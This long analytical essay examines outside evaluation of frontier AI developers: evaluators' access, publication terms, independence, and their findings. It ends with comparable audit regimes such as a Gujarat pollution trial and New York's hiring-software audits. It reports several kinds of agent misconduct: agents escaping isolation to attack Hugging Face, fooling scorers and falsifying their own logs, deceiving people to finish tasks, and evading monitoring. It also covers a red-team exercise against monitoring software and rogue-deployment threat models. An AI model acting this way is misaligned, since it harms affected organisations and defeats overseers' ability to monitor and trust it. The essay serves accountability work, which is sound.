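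| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | Number unclear; OpenAI approves each person | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety cases | Approved researchers | Alignment tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more access | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Models' internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Monitoring, debugging and alignment | OpenAI redacts confidential information | Unclear |

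Under a large exception in its publication terms, Transluce could not tell the public if it found that an unreleased model was deceiving its users. It could tell the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full report. Yet Apollo wanted embedded evaluators mainly because some of the worst risks arise while only the company is using a model.

Apollo faces a different restriction, which bars it from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo has the monitoring logs, it can check the claim and publish what it finds. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but the public might never learn that the monitor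 was off.

This rule protects OpenAI against rumours, and a careful auditor would want to corroborate an engineer's story anyway. But OpenAI controls much of the evidence that could corroborate it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

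### Saying what the evaluator could not see

Meta-transparency is an evaluator's right to say publicly what it could not examine or publish. Transluce has promised to report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. METR also says its report on Anthropic will describe the limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

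METR states at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report* that, except where the report says otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can then stop worrying about most of the missing text.

A METR report published on 5 November was a harder test because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. The report examined how quickly Anthropic was developing its models, and the project was separate from the embedded scheme. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. The public knew that evidence was missing and why, but still had to trust METR's conclusions without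 seeing all the evidence, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

Meta-transparency is a weaker remedy when the evaluator hasn't seen the evidence either. Suppose, with invented figures, that one company in ten is hiding a serious incident. Half of those companies would refuse to show an evaluator their incident logs, and so would a fifth of the rest, for legitimate security reasons. After a refusal, the chance that the company is hiding something is:

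(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.22

News of the refusal raises the reader's suspicion that the company has something to hide from 10% to 22%. Most companies that refused would still have nothing to hide, and the logs could have shown whether this one did. If refusals became routine, they would no longer distinguish one company from another.

An evaluator can disclose only the limits on its access that it knows about. It can report that OpenAI declined to show it a particular test, but it can't report missing a conversation between two engineers that it had no way of knowing about. Contact with employees is therefore important, because they can tell an evaluator which records to request.

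### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Transluce, one of the evaluators, states that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee, which is the clearest evidence that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. That proposal said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

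Critics mostly object to the limits on what evaluators can learn informally. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and adds that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would probably discourage an employee who wanted to complain about a manager.

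Mowshowitz adds that none of the four pilots is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had described such checks as one of the main jobs of embedded evaluators, and they are also where inside access should help most.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro reports that evaluators can get source code and talk to the engineers responsible for the work, depending on what each evaluation needs.

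OpenAI is right that standards are lacking, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, September 2026) makes the same point. But a company knows what its own employees can see without an industry standard, and Anthropic gave METR close to that level of access a month before OpenAI announced its pilots. The lack of standards explains cautious publication rules better than it explains the missing Slack access.

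I think the risk of leaks is a stronger defence of OpenAI's decision to limit its evaluators to approved contacts. CNA reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, and METR now has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic addressed this by isolating the team of six, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. OpenAI could impose a similar rule without restricting whom its evaluators can contact.

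Some critics still welcome the pilots. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes on how narrow METR's task was, considers them reasonable collaborations if they lead to broader ones. Mowshowitz calls the evaluators credible and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to hire them. The terms are also better than those of the summer, when METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, with broader access and lasting about eight weeks. If it begins on much the same terms as the first, OpenAI's assurance that access will deepen will look much weaker.

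### The dismissed researchers

In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information, but two of them say they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators that carried it out.

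The three have since criticised the pilots. Korbak calls Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to drop quietly. Mikita Balesni recalls that in his last week at the company, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why anyone was still negotiating when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

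The three are former employees in a dispute with OpenAI, so they have reason to judge it harshly, but they also know more than most critics about how it deals with evaluators. The published terms support much of what they say about access, though they don't show why OpenAI dismissed them. Both accounts of the dismissals may be true, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know.

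OpenAI could make its remaining staff less nervous about talking to assessors by stating in writing what staff may share and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. Anthropic came closer to this by instructing its staff to treat METR's team as colleagues, with a short list of exceptions.

### Money and other ties

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, far more than the several million that Brundage and colleagues estimate for even the most demanding audit, though not all of it has to go to Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator”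 partnership* reports that the arrangement is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can use other evaluators.

Accenture also sells Anthropic's technology. In 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. They also planned a joint product built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture has projected that its work with important AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, will more than double in the coming year. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, the finding could hurt sales at Accenture, its parent company.

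On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The letter's minimum conditions, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment to the evaluator should depend on its findings.

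Accenture seems to fail the letter's condition about other business. Anthropic's funding of Accenture's evaluations would itself be acceptable under the letter if it did not depend on the results. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term, but decided to pay Accenture directly because it considered the work important and urgent.

METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties would not breach the letter's minimum conditions, which concern ownership, business and payment, but they could still influence an evaluator's judgement. METR should therefore disclose them and keep people with close personal connections to Anthropic off the team.

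Goodfire's position is more awkward because its work at OpenAI looks to Mowshowitz like contract work, and a report written mainly to help OpenAI's researchers serves a different purpose from an audit. But Goodfire is unlikely to be desperate to please OpenAI. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down.

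Evaluators who take no money from a company may still depend on its goodwill. Transluce charges OpenAI nothing, but OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on its requests for more access. Transluce also hopes to return in 2027, which it can do only if OpenAI agrees.

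## What have outside assessments of frontier developers found?

An evaluator that hopes a company will invite it back has a reason to keep its criticism mild. The assessments published so far offer some evidence of whether evaluators hold back. In a useful assessment, the assessors find something the developer missed, state their disagreements publicly, or get the developer to change something.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

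Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments that its models posed little risk of catastrophe.

| Review | Non-public evidence | METR's view of the conclusion | A main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, samples of test data, interviews with staff | Agreed | The models might reason about bad aims without writing it down |
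| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed | Opus 4.6 may have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests |
| May 2026: automation of research by Opus 4.6 | A supplement on the evidence, survey questions, written answers | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate | Anthropic relied on a small staff survey |

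METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion every time, but its detailed verdicts were more critical. Anthropic's argument about sabotage by Opus 4.6 relied heavily on the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR was uncertain about this claim. It also pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

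METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. That is reasonable evidence, but it is only available after a model's release.

The May review found a factual error in Anthropic's report of an employee survey. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so it covered both a 1% and a 49% chance. Five employees initially gave other answers. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

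One answer had been miscounted. The mistake would not have changed the conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it, but readers of the published report could not have found it. During the 2025 review, METR's list of objections shrank from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant, partly because Anthropic revised its text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that some of the remaining objections were new.

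These were changes to documents. METR also recommended practical measures, such as better incident tracking, but its reviews do not show whether Anthropic adopted them. After the pilot, METR acknowledged that it had assumed Anthropic was answering in good faith and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

The reviews also came late. By the time METR published its assessment of the February report in May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither document covered.

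### How fast is Anthropic speeding up?

In the same review, METR objected that Anthropic had considered only the complete automation of research. Models might speed up progress dramatically while people still chose its direction. Six months later, METR reported that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work considerably.

METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this figure is also very uncertain. METR also warned that the underlying benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real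 improvement.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, consistent with its criticism of the staff survey in May.

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. This is the plainest public disagreement between METR and Anthropic so far, and an audit for safety-washing should look for this kind of gap. Readers cannot tell how large the gap was, however, because Anthropic's redactions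 kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR's Ajeya Cotra went further than the report. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat quotes him promising that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy, and take new safety measures. That would be a substantial response, though the promise alone does not show that METR's findings prompted it.

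METR had far less access when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. It could use the model through an API for ten business days, and it tested the model on five tasks. METR (2026) drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its thresholds. A customer who knew only that METR had evaluated Opus 5.5 could easily assume it had done both.

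### Looking inside four companies

For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using their most capable models internally in February and March 2026. It asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

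METR gave little weight to artificial tests of misalignment. It relied more on incidents, some of which the companies had reported to it privately, and on cases of agents cheating in its own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or appear to finish, the work. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

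A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but the software would have detected the plan almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes. METR found this reassuring because the most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. The result would be less reassuring if models learned to control what they wrote.

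METR and Redwood found further weaknesses when they tested OpenAI's monitoring that summer, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the exercise, so it might have found some of the weaknesses itself. Even so, the exercise is fairly good evidence that outsiders can find flaws a developer has missed and get it to act.

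### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents that were supposed to be isolated began to communicate. They gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that only OpenAI used.

OpenAI invited three outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back after they raised questions about how it had assembled the data and noted that the data were incomplete. They eventually had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including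 the agents' private reasoning.

About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored their answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues concluded that stealing the answers was not the main motive.

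The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. Auditors often treat logs as the most objective evidence available, so this finding gives them reason to check that an agent could not have altered the logs.

The three investigators had six days, so each would have had to read nearly 3,900 messages a day, not counting the transcripts. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. These AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made a number of errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The investigators did not catch the AI readers lying, but Redwood Research says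 the investigators were not confident that they would have noticed.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents can be as useless to them as none. The Hugging Face investigators did get help from OpenAI's staff, and AI readers let them cover much more material in the time they had. Their main counts and their account of the agents' motives are probably sound, but I have less confidence in the individual anecdotes that they could not check by hand.

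The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned remedies or earlier incidents in training, so we cannot judge from it whether OpenAI responded adequately. OpenAI tightened its controls that summer, but after such a public failure it would have had strong reasons to do so even without the investigation.

Some critics thought OpenAI was getting credit for an independent investigation while imposing restrictive terms on it. One wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. METR itself has called for deeper access in future. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

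### Government tests before release

The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart found safety problems in some models before release, and the developers fixed them. These were successes, but companies have little reason to resist such fixes, since a repaired safeguard usually helps them too. The fixes are weaker evidence of what a company would do if a government tester recommended delaying a valuable product for months.

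In September 2026, the UK institute published findings on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web.

OpenAI had claimed that Astra was better aligned than Sol, partly because it drew about half as many flags in simulated coding work. The institute's result suggests the opposite, but the two findings do not strictly conflict, because they come from different tasks. A more capable model may also succeed at attacks that a weaker one would attempt and fail. Readers would need to know how often each model attempted attacks to distinguish worse alignment from greater capability.

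The institute's result is useful because it shows a risk that OpenAI's comparison could have hidden. However, the institute published it more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model, and it is unclear whether OpenAI changed anything in response.

### When testers miss a danger or create one

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. An outside tester had run some of these tests, and its independence from Anthropic did not make it any better at keeping a model contained.

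These incidents count against outside testing differently from a missed finding, because the tests themselves did harm. They don't show that in-house testing is safer, since OpenAI was running its own tests when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Every organisation that tests a model's hacking skills needs strong containment, which a small non-profit may find harder to provide than a large developer. Whoever checks the evaluators should check their containment as well as their independence.

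Assessors have also failed to flag some dangers. METR's summary of its *Frontier Risk Report* warned that agents could start unauthorised projects, but did not mention that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents might find one another and divide up the work. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, weeks before some copies of it took part in the attack. Tests of one agent at a time are unlikely to reveal what a large group will do.

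OpenAI had its own earlier warning. Its agents were already leaving each other messages on 26 June. The company paused some tests in early July, wiped the messages and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents set up the message board that they later used in the attack. An outside assessor with access to the records of the first episode might have questioned the restart, but the record contains no evidence that anyone outside OpenAI had seen those records.

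Other dangers fell outside the agreed scope of the assessments. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. METR published two reviews of Anthropic during those months, but both concerned sabotage by the model, so it had no particular reason to check the filters. METR is hardly to blame for this, but a reader who took the two reviews as a general endorsement of Anthropic's safety would have been badly misled.

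In August 2026, Transluce reported that frontier models behaved differently depending on who they believed they were talking to. They tended to give more cautious answers and reason at greater length with employees of AI companies. Krywko notes that the effects were small on average. But if models respond to evaluators in the same way, an assessor who works inside a company could get a slightly flattering picture without anyone intending it.

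### Do assessments mainly help the companies?

Some campaigners against the development of superintelligence think outside evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that evaluations make sense only if someone has the power to stop a dangerous model. Otherwise, they say, the company gets free testing and a reputation for openness, and can release the model whatever the evaluator finds. They say they know of no model that a company has had to block or delay because of an outside evaluation.

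They also object that evaluations reverse the burden of proof. In their view, a company that might endanger everyone should have to show that its work is safe, but with evaluations, outsiders have to show that a particular model is dangerous. Even an accurate finding that a model cannot yet cause a catastrophe might make the public complacent.

Finally, the critics doubt that evaluators are independent. Companies decide when evaluators get access and on what terms, and many evaluators used to work for AI companies or may want to later. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, tells Krywko that having evaluators work alongside a company's staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

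Wijk and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this worry. They disclose that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. This affected judgement calls they made in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Their disclosure helps readers judge the report, but readers still can't know what they would have written if OpenAI had been legally required to give them access.

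Defenders of evaluations reply that several places now have AI safety laws, and that evaluators helped to bring some of them about. Legislators can more easily require outside checks if somebody already knows how to do them. On the burden of proof, defenders say that most legal systems permit an activity until the public persuades legislators to restrict it, and that evidence from evaluators can help with that. They also regard some movement of staff between companies and evaluators as unavoidable, because so few people have the expertise. Financial regulators have the same problem.

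The critics seem right that assessors have little power over developers. The assessors could not have stopped a release or a training run in any of the cases described here, and they obtained only fixes that companies were willing to make. The suspicion that evaluators will not say anything unwelcome is harder to support. While still relying on Anthropic for access, METR publicly called part of the company's evidence inadequate and later said that a public risk report understated what was happening inside the company.

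Whether the companies gain undeserved credibility depends a good deal on how they use the results. A developer would be reporting selectively if it quoted METR's agreement that a risk is very low but left out METR's finding that the developer's own evidence was inadequate.

### Assessments the public never sees

There are still very few published assessments of frontier developers, and METR carried out or helped with most of those described here. Their strengths and weaknesses may therefore reflect METR more than outside assessment in general. A newer or less well-funded organisation might find less, or give in more easily when a company objected.

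Companies also chose most of the assessors and decided whether to admit them. The four developers in the *Frontier Risk Report* all volunteered. A developer with more to hide would have had less reason to take part, so results from these four may make the industry look safer than it is. Others can sometimes request a review but don't. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to ask for an outside review of the August risk report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that document, notes that the trust had not done so.

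Unpublished findings could distort the record further. Suppose, hypothetically, that assessors complete ten assessments and four are seriously critical. If companies block publication of two of those four, the public sees eight assessments, two of them critical. The apparent rate of serious criticism falls from 40% to 25%, even though nothing published is false.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's May review but did not use it, and it made no redactions. It also let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so if the review had never appeared, people would have known to ask why. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason, and AI developers could likewise announce each outside assessment before it starts.

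## Do auditors chosen and paid by the audited company tell the truth?

In most industries that use outside audits, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Under this auditee-pays model, an auditor may lose a client by reporting bad news and attract others by being known as lenient. Frontier developers have so far also chosen most of their own assessors, even when they do not pay them.

The best evidence on how being chosen and paid by the audited company affects auditors' honesty comes from a randomised trial among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether auditors' reports became more truthful when the researchers changed how auditors got their work and their pay.

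### The old system in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting kinds of plant in Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. A plant that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

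The regulator considered the audit reports too inaccurate to use, and industry went to court to have the scheme abolished because the regulator did not follow up on them. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000. At these prices, many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

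### What the trial changed

The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes together:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
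- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, to compare it with the new one. The auditors there did not expect re-checks, and the results did not affect their pay. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single audit could differ from its re-check even if the auditor reported honestly. But across many audits, such differences should make plants look too dirty about as often as too clean.

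The mismatches under the old system overwhelmingly favoured the plants. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, auditors placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the legal limit and the limit itself, a range where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. The re-checks found only 19% of plants in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the re-checks found 59%.

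The table covers all the pollutants in the re-checked sample. The last row assumes that the re-checks were right.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |
| Largest possible share of auditors' passing readings that were true | 66% | 92% |

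The new system reduced false passes by about 80%. But for particulate matter, auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the limit, while the re-checks found 14%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. They reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at those under the old one, so the improvement cannot be due only to the new system attracting more honest firms.

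About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. Plants under the new system polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

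The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest audits probably mattered most to these plants because the regulator was far more likely to punish extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found one more than ten times over the limit.

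### Which change made the difference?

The researchers tested the four changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately, so the trial cannot show which of them caused the results.

Paying auditors for accuracy and re-checking their work may each have had an effect. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend. Audit firms that had recently been re-checked reported more accurately even at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there too. Neither comparison was randomised, so other explanations are possible.

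Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have worked. Duflo and colleagues argue that an auditor whom nobody checks can pocket a larger fee or share it with the plant. Re-checks alone would also be weak if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. A randomly assigned auditor will still skimp on measurements if the fee doesn't cover their cost. Copying only one of the four changes may therefore achieve much less than the trial's results suggest.

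The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. But the trial lasted only two years, and the people doing the re-checks might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period. Money raised for the study also funded the central pool, so the trial did not test whether plants would agree to pay into one. The new system also did little about plants that avoided audits altogether. About 30% of the plants under it submitted no report each year, much as before.

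### The record of multi-stakeholder schemes

Some industries have tried to make audits more credible by involving more parties in running them. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined 40 schemes that set standards affecting human rights. MSI Integrity defined these schemes as having a governing body with several kinds of member, standards that applied across borders, and some way of assuring the public that companies met those standards, such as monitoring or a complaints procedure.

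After ten years of research on multi-stakeholder initiatives (MSIs), MSI Integrity concluded that "this grand experiment has failed". Its summary, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs*, judged the initiatives ineffective at holding companies to account, protecting people from abuses or helping victims obtain a remedy. MSI Integrity still considered them useful places for companies and others to learn, talk and build trust.

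A factory fire in Karachi shows how badly certification can fail. In September 2012, the fire killed more than 250 workers at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory that had been certified only weeks earlier under SA8000, a labour standard that covers health and safety. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but many of the workers were trapped by locked exits and barred windows, hazards an inspection can detect.

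One disaster does not show how often certified factories are dangerous. MSI Integrity's study was a synthesis of research with no randomised comparison, so it cannot show how workers would have fared without the schemes. In *Rethinking MSIs*, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic answered "not so fast" to the suggestion that it was time to abandon the schemes, and pointed to fatal weaknesses in national and global governance that the events of 2020 had exposed. Where governments do not enforce their own labour laws, even a weak private scheme might be better than nothing.

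Defenders have a better argument in the Gujarat trial. Third-party audits looked like a failure under Gujarat's old system, but the same audit firms became far more truthful when the rules changed. A poor record may therefore be a reason to redesign a scheme. But Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, while a voluntary scheme can usually do little more than expel a member.

### New York's audits of hiring software

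New York City's Local Law 144 is an early test of mandatory algorithm audits. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to select people for jobs or promotions have had to hire an independent auditor every year to test the tools for racial and sex bias. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 22.5%, and the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, however, so an employer that publishes a very low ratio can still comply.

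In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had published an audit, 13 had published a notice to candidates, and only 11 had published both.

The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law by publishing no audit. Some may not have used an automated tool. Others may have decided theirs fell outside the law, which covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it, for example by producing a score that counts for more than any other criterion. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much weight their managers gave the score, which outsiders can't see. An employer might also have posted its audit somewhere obscure, or still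 be looking for an auditor.

Researchers could count the employers that had visibly complied, but could not tell how many had failed to comply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published results looked remarkably good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But people in the audit industry interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several audit providers said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit.

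An honest audit does the public little good if the employer can suppress it, and employers have a financial motive to do so. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty for non-compliance at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more. One employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the researchers could not establish why.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 of these audits and found further problems. Some used test data in questionable ways, and others combined data without explaining how. Missing information about applicants' race or sex could also hide a low ratio. Suppose that a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and that another 100 applicants have not stated their sex. If 60 of those were men, of whom the tool selected 30, and 40 were women, of whom it selected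 ten, the true ratio would be:

(55 / 140) / (80 / 160) ≈ 0.79

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the audits because the city keeps no public collection of them. Some employers and auditors had posted a new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results. The researchers recommend a central archive and a standard format.

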